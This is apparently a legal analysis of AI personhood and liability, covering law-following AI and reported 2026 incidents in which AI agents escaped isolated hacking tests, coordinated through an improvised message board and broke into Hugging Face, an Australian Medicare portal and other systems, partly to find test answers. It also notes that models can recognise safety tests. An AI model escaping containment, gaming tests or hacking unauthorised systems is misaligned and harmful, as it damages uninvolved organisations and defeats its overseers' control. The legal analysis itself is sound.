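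In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. The European Commission did not adopt the idea, and EU advisory bodies rejected it because it could help companies evade liability.

Some American states have banned AI personhood by statute. Idaho was the first, in July 2022, with a law that also denies personhood to animals and inanimate objects, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These laws stop government bodies from recognising an AI system as a legal person, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. In March 2026, Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026)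 lists bills pending in five more states that June.

Supporters of AI personhood bans have different aims. An Idaho legislator did not want children to be "inferior to artificial intelligences". The sponsor of Ohio's bill wants to stop people from blaming AI for what they do with it, according to Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). California's AB 316 does much the same without deciding what AI is. Ohio's bill would also declare AI systems nonsentient and forbid people to marry them. In News From The States' *Ohio's AI personhood ban risks outlawing future*, the directors of the Laboratory for the Future of Citizenship, a research group, object that the bill would settle a question of metaphysics by statute.

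The bans may also leave a gap, because a law that denies personhood only to the software would not affect the legal personhood of a company the software runs. Gervais and Nay point out that in several states an AI system can already run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight.

### The fictive and actual approaches

O'Keefe describes two solutions to the law-grounding problem. Under the "fictive approach", the test is whether a human who did the same thing as the AI agent would have broken the law. The agent itself would have no duties, so saying that it committed extortion would be shorthand for saying that a human who did the same thing would have. The "actual approach" changes the law to make the agent a "legal actor", an entity that has legal duties but not necessarily rights.

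The fictive approach is easier to adopt because it needs no new legal category and matches how people already talk. Lawyers reason similarly about the British king. He is immune from prosecution, but they can still call his acts lawful or unlawful. California and New York have already put the idea into their frontier AI laws, which refer to conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026, *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*). By Fuller's standard this is a fairly safe fiction, since nobody will mistake the model for a human.

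O'Keefe nevertheless prefers the actual approach in some cases, mainly because AI agents may do things no human can, such as copying themselves, erasing their own memories, or predicting almost perfectly what their copies are thinking. Suppose two competing landlords each let a copy of the same model set their rents. Each copy predicts what the other will do, and both raise rents by 10% without exchanging a message. American antitrust law generally requires an agreement, so two human managers who independently raised rents would not have broken it. But human managers could not have predicted each other so well, so it is unclear what the comparison proves. Mukherjee and Chang cite a 2020 experiment in which pricing algorithms learned to charge more than competitive prices without communicating.

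Making the two copies legal actors would not solve this problem by itself, because the same antitrust law would apply to them. Legislators would also have to write a rule for AI agents, for example that copies of one model count as having agreed when they set prices for competitors. O'Keefe's next reason is that no human could break a law written only for AI, so the fictive approach can't be used to determine whether an agent has broken it. However, legislators could place the duty on the landlords or the developer, as they did in the frontier laws.

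O'Keefe's third reason is that courts could apply *respondeat superior* without further changes. The doctrine requires an agent to breach a duty, which an AI agent could do if it had real duties. O'Keefe accepts that courts could extend the fiction to cover this too, but would rather solve several problems with one change.

It is debatable whether anything can have duties without rights. A New York judge wrote in 2015 that personhood has no "in-between" position for the purpose of establishing rights, as Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) note in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* O'Keefe replies that the law can coherently impose duties alone, and that legislators could add rights later but need not. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, looks for a precedent in Spanish law, which recognises some entities without legal personality. For example, an estate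 that no heir has yet accepted can owe tax. But the estate has assets to pay with, whereas an AI agent usually has none.

### Agents that refuse illegal orders

A legal duty does little good if the AI agent ignores it, so O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose "law-following AI", agents that developers design to refuse illegal actions even when users order or reward such actions. They contrast these with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their users and break the law whenever that serves the users' interests.

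Liability alone does not eliminate henchmen, because a clever henchman avoids only the violations that it expects to cost its user more than they bring in. Suppose a company could make $1 million by stealing a rival's customer list, with a 5% chance of getting caught and paying $10 million. The expected penalty is $500,000, so a henchman would steal the list. The penalty would have to exceed $20 million to change its decision. A law-following agent would refuse whatever the expected gain or penalty.

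O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for requiring AI agents to follow the law is strongest in government, where immunity often protects officials and the state from lawsuits. Human officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders, and a government staffed by AI henchmen would lose that safeguard. In high-stakes settings like this, they would require proof that an agent follows the law before anyone may deploy it. They also suggest technical measures to prevent AI henchmen from running on large computing systems.

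Such proof would be hard to obtain. A test would have to include illegal orders that the agent believes nobody will discover, since even a henchman refuses the risky ones. Kolt and colleagues note that AI systems can sometimes recognise safety tests, so a henchman could behave well until the test ended. An agent's refusals during testing would then be weak evidence of how it would act once deployed, and a regulator would also need evidence from its training or from monitoring its work.

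Developers must also decide which laws an agent should follow. O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively put core criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law ahead of niche rules. They would consider letting an agent take some legal risk, since an agent that refused whenever the law was unclear would be of little use. It is also difficult to decide which country's law should apply. A user in one country might ask an agent running on servers in another to buy medicine from a third. Kolt and colleagues say the choice could depend on the location of the system, its servers, its developer, its user or the people it affects. Their argument for using law at all depends on democratic institutions having made it, so it is weaker in a country where the law forbids criticising the government.

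Developers can build law-following agents without waiting for legislators to make those agents legal actors. Kolt and colleagues note that an agent could respect copyright while building a website whether or not copyright law binds it. Some companies already instruct their agents to follow the law. The fictive approach is enough to define law-following behaviour for most existing laws, so the design requirement is easier to adopt than the new legal status.

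### Operational agency

Mukherjee and Chang propose a method called "operational agency", which uses an AI system's behaviour as evidence about the people behind it. A court would treat what the system was built to pursue as evidence of its makers' intent, what it could predict as evidence of what they should have foreseen, and its safeguards as evidence of how much care they took. The court would then map the people, companies and AI systems involved, and judge how much each link between them contributed to the harm.

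Mukherjee and Chang call this fiction "permeable" because the court looks through the AI system to the human choices that shaped it. A corporation, by contrast, can shield the people behind it.

One of their examples is an October 2023 accident in which a human driver hit a pedestrian, who was thrown into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi's software mistook the collision for a side impact, so the taxi pulled over instead of staying where it was. It dragged the trapped pedestrian about 20 feet, at up to 7 miles an hour.

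Nobody was driving the taxi, so Mukherjee and Chang focus on the link between Cruise and its software. The taxi's sensors had detected and tracked the pedestrian, and someone getting trapped under a car is an obvious danger after a crash. The safeguards were also inadequate, since Waymo, a rival, had written in a published guide that its cars brake to a full stop after a collision. Mukherjee and Chang conclude that the evidence supports claims for defective design and corporate negligence.

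Mukherjee and Chang rely partly on hindsight, citing Cruise's investigation and recall after the accident as evidence that Cruise should have known about the fault. A recall shows what a company learned later, and American courts generally do not accept later repairs as proof of earlier negligence. The comparison with Waymo is more persuasive, but it could also support an ordinary product claim.

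The method adds more when an AI system makes several decisions between a person's instruction and the harm. In an invented example, a user asks an agent for a market report, and the agent launches other agents that copy protected material. Its log contains a warning that copyright infringement is likely, then a note that it is proceeding anyway. Mukherjee and Chang would treat the developer as knowing what was in the log. The user would bear little blame if innocent, but much more if they had told the agent to get past a competitor's access controls.

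This rule could encourage developers to log less, unless courts or legislators penalised missing records. Mukherjee and Chang also want to count the knowledge in a model's training data, though they leave the limits to the courts. Training data drawn from much of the internet probably includes descriptions of almost every danger, so without strict limits almost all harm would be foreseeable. That would undermine their safe harbour, under which a careful developer is not liable for harm that nobody could have predicted.

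### Intent without a mind

Gervais and Nay separate three issues that arguments about AI often mix. Status concerns whether an AI system is a legal person. Attribution concerns whether a court should treat its conduct as intentional, and whose conduct it is. Governance covers insurance, regulation and other ways to manage the harm. They would keep AI's legal status unchanged and let courts attribute intent for one legal purpose at a time, so a court could treat the same act as intentional in a tort case but not in a criminal one.

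They propose five factors: how independently the system acted, whether it kept pursuing a goal despite obstacles, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and whether it worked in a sensitive setting such as health care. The proposal could fill a gap in the instrument rule, under which customers misled by a chatbot may have a negligence claim but not a fraud claim. If a court treated the chatbot's deception as intentional and attributed it to the company, the fraud claim might succeed.

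Gervais and Nay tested persistence by telling an AI agent to build a web server with a login system, then introducing problems such as missing software, blocked files and corrupted settings. In 50 trials the agent never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. It succeeded most often when all the problems occurred together, apparently because it had to replace its whole approach instead of patching it.

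Courts often infer purpose from this kind of persistence, but the experiment shows only that the agent was trying to build a server, which is lawful. A fraud victim would need evidence that the agent was trying to deceive, for example that it tried one false story after another until somebody paid. The factor about explaining behaviour also seems out of place. Being unable to reconstruct why a system acted may be a good reason to make the company prove it was not at fault, but it is not evidence that the system had a purpose.

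### Fictional personhood and legal identity

Alexander, Simon and Pinard think the law may be able to handle today's disputes while treating AI systems as objects. They expect more trouble from some future systems, especially humanlike robots, because people may want to marry them, leave them money or set them free. They think treating such robots as objects could produce contradictory rulings, and they judge each alternative by whether it would keep the law coherent.

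Alexander and colleagues distinguish two kinds of legal person. Fictional persons, such as corporations, exist because the law creates them, and lawmakers can abolish them. When a country makes a river a legal person, the legal person is, strictly speaking, an organisation with rights and duties concerning the river. Natural persons exist before the law recognises them. Their "legal identity", which governments usually record at birth, gives them basic rights, including the right to life and freedom from slavery. Alexander and colleagues stress that these are separate categories, which other writers on AI personhood often confuse.

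Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, would instead divide personhood into separate rights and duties, and give an AI system only the useful ones. They imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it harmed someone, a court could seize its money or "arrest" its software, as courts arrest ships. This would help a victim with nobody else to sue. But an agent could be harder to arrest than a ship, because it may have copies on servers in several countries.

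### Who pays, and who changes the system

Each approach has to determine who compensates the victim and who fixes the system so that it doesn't cause the same harm again.

| Approach | Who pays | Who changes the system |
|---|---|---|
| Fictive approach | Whoever the statute makes liable | Whoever the statute requires to do so |
| Legal actor designed to follow the law | The company, through employer liability or fines | The developer, before deployment |
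| Operational agency | The people and companies at fault, or nobody if the harm was unforeseeable | The defendant, to avoid another claim |
| Gervais and Nay's attribution | The people and companies behind the system, perhaps through compulsory insurance | The defendant, with regulators able to require records and safer design |
| Fictional personhood | The new legal person, if it has money | Whoever manages it |
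| Legal identity | The AI system, if it has money | Unclear, because the system would have rights of its own |

In the Cruise case, regulators acted before any court had assigned blame for the accident. California suspended the company's driverless permits within weeks, and Cruise recalled the software in November 2023. Cruise later faced penalties of $112,500, $1.5 million and $500,000 for incomplete or false reports about the accident, not for the manoeuvre.

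Fictional personhood could leave victims with less than they would receive today. Suppose the company behind the health assistant made the assistant a legal person with $1 million of insurance, and the law shielded the company from further liability. The 10 patients, who lost $400,000 each, would receive $100,000 each. The other $3 million would go unpaid, and the company would have less reason to buy a safeguard. Legislators could require $4 million of insurance, but they could require the company to buy it without creating a new legal person.

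Legal identity would make an AI system harder to change. A company can currently retrain or delete a faulty assistant whenever it likes. If the assistant had rights resembling a human's right to life, the company might need a court's permission first, and dangerous errors could continue in the meantime.

Designing the assistant to follow the law would not have prevented the wrong medical advice, because the assistant made a mistake and a willingness to obey the law does not supply medical knowledge. If the assistant were a legal actor, a court could find that it had breached a duty of care, but the court would still have to decide what care to expect of it.

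The design would better address the $900 order if it included a rule against spending people's money without their authority. Entering the pharmacy's website is a harder case. Ignoring a ban on bots may breach only the site's terms, so developers would have to decide whether following the law includes keeping contracts. Even an assistant that followed the law perfectly could keep recommending the sponsored supplement unless a consumer law or a fiduciary duty forbade it.

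## July to December 2026: break-ins by AI agents as a test of the categories

In 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of several organisations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all confirmed cases, which happened while the companies were testing their models or using them internally. No customer was involved, and the organisations the agents broke into had never agreed to deal with them. The incidents are therefore a hard test for the legal categories, most of which assume a sale, a client or a job.

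### What happened

In early summer OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off some of the safeguards its public models have, and ran the test in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which staff traced to AI agents communicating through an improvised message board. The staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In July the agents got out of the test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the answers to the test.

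Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and contacted law enforcement, as Above the Law reports. It announced the break-in on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI (2026) confirmed that its models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that OpenAI said it had never intended to release. OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. The models also got into four accounts on other services. The evaluator METR later found that about 700 agents had carried out the attack and that more than 1,200 had used the message board, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

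The Australian case happened earlier but became public later. On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get unpublished data from one government agency. It then broke into a statistics portal that another agency, Services Australia, runs for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records.

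Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing past test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public, and staff found the message a day and a half later. Services Australia heard nothing for 83 days after the break-in, and OpenAI knew about it for 29 of those days. OpenAI apologised on 29 September.

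OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check the records of its own cybersecurity tests, where it found similar cases. At the end of July it reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, *AI Gone Rogue*, 2026). Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a "misconfiguration" had left some of the tests connected. It had disclosed a fourth case by 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic also blamed the models for discounting evidence that the systems were real.

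CNN reported in August that a Meta model had entered another company's systems during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three.

### The intent problem in hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Amazon invoked against Perplexity, punishes whoever "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. "Whoever" includes companies, as the law firm Shumaker notes, so prosecutors could charge OpenAI. But they would have to prove that OpenAI intended the access, and nobody there chose to enter Hugging Face. The agents can't be defendants, because the law treats them as tools. Cohen and colleagues wrote in August that no court had decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion.

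Cohen and colleagues think prosecutors could use a clause of the act that mentions recklessness. They argue that a company that disables a powerful model's safeguards while leaving it some connection to outside networks may be disregarding a known risk. But the clause applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer and as a result "recklessly causes damage", so the access must be intentional even if the damage is reckless. A victim who sues under the act has the same difficulty, since the act allows lawsuits only over violations of it.

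The two precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite differ from the Hugging Face break-in, where the entry itself was unintended. In 1991 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers. In 2021 another court let a car owner sue Porsche over a remote software update that caused unintended damage. Morris and Porsche both meant their software to enter other people's machines and misjudged what it would do there.

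The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* argues that it can't be right for nobody to be liable. Its example is a programmer who tells a bot to make as much money as possible, and the bot then robs a bank. The intuition is reasonable, but criminal guilt and liability for compensation are separate. The programmer could be innocent of robbery and still have to compensate the bank for carelessly releasing the bot.

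In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order telling the attorney general to prioritise hacking cases that involve AI. The order could lead to more prosecutions, but an executive order can't change what prosecutors must prove.

Australian law has a similar gap, because its offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

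### The Hugging Face break-in under each category

**Instrument.** If the models were OpenAI's tools, their acts would count as OpenAI's own. OpenAI was clearly the user, because it built the models, ran them and set the task. Hugging Face could sue for negligence, and where California law applied, AB 316 would prevent OpenAI from arguing that the models had acted autonomously. OpenAI could still argue that nobody could have foreseen an "unprecedented" incident, but the models were being tested for hacking ability, which made hacking fairly foreseeable. The greater obstacle may be the rule that negligence law seldom compensates strangers for purely financial loss. No court has decided whether that rule covers the cost of investigating and repairing an AI break-in.

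**Product.** Strict product liability in American law applies to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products, and OpenAI never supplied the prototype to anyone. GPT-5.6 Sol is a commercial model, but the version tested had weaker safeguards than the one customers used, and Hugging Face's complaint is mainly about how OpenAI ran the test. No court has decided whether a developer's internal use of a model can count as distributing it. The EU's new directive covers internal use, but only individuals can claim under it, and Hugging Face is a company.

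If the models were employees, OpenAI would probably have to pay. It could argue that the break-in was a frolic, meaning that the models were acting for their own purposes, because it had tried to confine the test to an isolated environment. But by its own account, the models were fixated on the task it had set. Courts often hold employers liable for staff who break the rules to get their work done. However, no court has yet treated software as an employee.

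The people on call on 27 June were employees in the ordinary sense, so if they were careless in letting the test continue, OpenAI would be vicariously liable for them without any legal fiction. Suppose pausing the test would have cost $200,000 and a break-in would cause $10 million of harm. If they should have concluded from the alert that the chance of a break-in was 5%, the expected harm was $500,000, and continuing was negligent. If they should have concluded that it was only 1%, the expected harm was $100,000, and continuing was reasonable. The case would therefore depend heavily on what the alert showed them. Hugging Face would still have to overcome the rule on financial loss.

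**Legal agent.** Much of agency law concerns whether a principal must honour a deal its agent made, and the agents here made no deal. In the Perplexity case, the Ninth Circuit could attribute the assistant's visits to a customer, but no customer was using OpenAI's agents, so OpenAI is the only possible principal. The agents also ran on OpenAI's own systems, which might have changed the result in the Perplexity case. Even if a court held that OpenAI had "accessed" Hugging Face, it would still have to decide whether OpenAI did so intentionally. No court has ruled on an intrusion by an AI agent that was not acting for a customer.

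Hugging Face could not rely on a fiduciary duty, because OpenAI had never undertaken to act for it. The same applies to Services Australia, and the law on this is settled.

**Covered entity.** California's SB 53 applies to large developers such as OpenAI, whether or not they have released the model involved. But its 15-day reporting deadline applies only to a "critical safety incident". Under the law's definition, stolen model weights or a loss of control count only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from one of the law's catastrophic risks also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

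Only the last of these could plausibly include the Hugging Face break-in. California's attorney general could argue that the agents had escaped OpenAI's controls and coordinated through a channel OpenAI had not approved. OpenAI could reply that escaping is not the same as deceiving anyone. No court has interpreted the definition. New York's 72-hour deadline does not take effect until January 2027.

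The state could also seek a penalty under SB 53 if OpenAI's published safety framework promised particular precautions for internal tests and OpenAI skipped them.

Even a broader definition would not have helped Services Australia much. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August, so a 15-day deadline would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before the company sent the email. But reports under SB 53 go to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the law does not require developers to tell victims or foreign governments.

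**Legal actor.** If the law placed duties directly on AI agents, a court could find that the models had broken it without looking for a human who intended the break-in. OpenAI would then be liable as their employer. But a model designed to follow the law would also have to recognise when the law applied. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, where hacking a target harms nobody. A law-following agent that believed this might also have broken in. This design would prevent such break-ins only if the agent checked whether its target was real and stopped when it had doubts. No country has adopted this category.

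### Proposals in Washington and Canberra

Several American bills and an Australian plan followed the disclosures. Some use an existing category, and others impose liability without one.

| Proposal | Stage | Category |
|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act, US Senate | Introduced 21 July | Mostly fiduciary |
| AI Kill Switch Act, US House | Announced 23 July | Covered entity |
| Duty of care for AI developers, US Senate | Under discussion in mid-September | Covered entity |
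| AI Agent Accountability Act, US Senate | Introduced by 1 October | None; it amends hacking law |
| Australian AI safety law | Bill planned for 2027 | Covered entity |
| Australian "failure to prevent" offence | An option that officials are studying | None |

Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on the day OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in, and cited the incident. An earlier draft would require AI agents to act "transparently in a user's best interest", according to a summary (Sen. Mark Warner's office, 2026). This resembles a fiduciary's duty of loyalty, but it would not have helped Hugging Face. The draft's requirement that agents show websites that they have valid authorisation is more relevant, but it suits agents that work openly for customers better than ones that have escaped from a test.

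The AI Kill Switch Act, sponsored by a Democrat and a Republican, would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to slow or shut down models the government considers too dangerous. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), the companies would also have to report incidents and build the technical means to shut their systems down. On 27 June, when the bill would have mattered most, the department could have intervened only if OpenAI had reported the alert. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described Senate talks about letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

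Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed the most direct answer to the intent problem, the AI Agent Accountability Act. Hawley held a hearing on rogue AI on 30 September. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that his call for new regulation put him at odds with much of his party and the White House. The two senators had introduced their bill by the next day, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026).

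The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and impose civil and criminal liability. In *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, the Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) describes two tests. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it failed to install reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could prosecute both operators and developers.

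OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, so it could hardly deny knowing that they might have some. A case against it as a developer would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. That is essentially the question in a negligence lawsuit, but the penalties would be criminal, and Murphy has said that executives could face prison. Criminal law usually requires a guiltier state of mind than "should have known". The knowledge test would also exclude few leading developers, because most advanced models can now do some hacking. Developers of open models would struggle to meet the safeguards test, since anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards.

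This approach differs from Hawley's earlier AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products (Sen. Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). In October, Hawley was still saying that AI developers should face product-liability standards (Krishnan 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). But product liability would be hard to apply to a prototype that nobody had bought. The new bill avoids that problem by making the developer liable for what its agent does.

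The bill would also apply to developers that agency law does not cover. If the hypothetical health assistant's entry into the pharmacy's website counted as hacking, the pharmacy could pursue the developer of the underlying model as well as the company running the assistant. It would have to show that the developer had not taken reasonable steps to prevent such behavior by its model.

**Australia.** The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet examined the Medicare incident in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* and found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's notice inadequate. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations, although some only call for officials to consider an idea.

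The Australian government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027 and to create an AI safety regulator. Companies could face significant penalties for breaching security rules, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to notify the government quickly. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), drawing on a Guardian report, adds that they might have to publish safety frameworks, as in California.

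A reporting deadline would work only if companies looked for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by reviewing old records nearly two months after it happened. If the deadline runs from the date a company discovers an incident, a company that never reviews its records never has to report. The law would therefore need to require monitoring too, or count the deadline from when a careful company would have noticed the incident.

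The proposed "failure to prevent" offence would apply to a company if a model it develops engages in harmful conduct and the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent ...". Australia already has a similar offence for bribery of foreign officials. A company can be guilty when someone working for it pays a bribe, even if its directors did not know, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. The AI version would put a model in the place of the person who paid the bribe, so prosecutors would not have to prove that anybody intended the harm.

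But "harmful conduct", unlike bribery, is not a defined crime. It could cover both breaking into a government portal and giving a patient the wrong advice about a medicine. Legislators could narrow the phrase by borrowing O'Keefe's fictive approach and asking whether the act would have been a crime if a human had done it deliberately.

According to Bot Mutiny, the AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable, because the companies are so rich that fines hardly affect them. The review also suggested protecting companies that report incidents and near misses, much as existing Australian rules limit how the government can use what companies disclose about cyberattacks. The two ideas could conflict, because a company may hesitate to report an incident if prosecutors could use the report to convict it or its executives. The planned law would have to settle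 whether prosecutors could use reports in this way.
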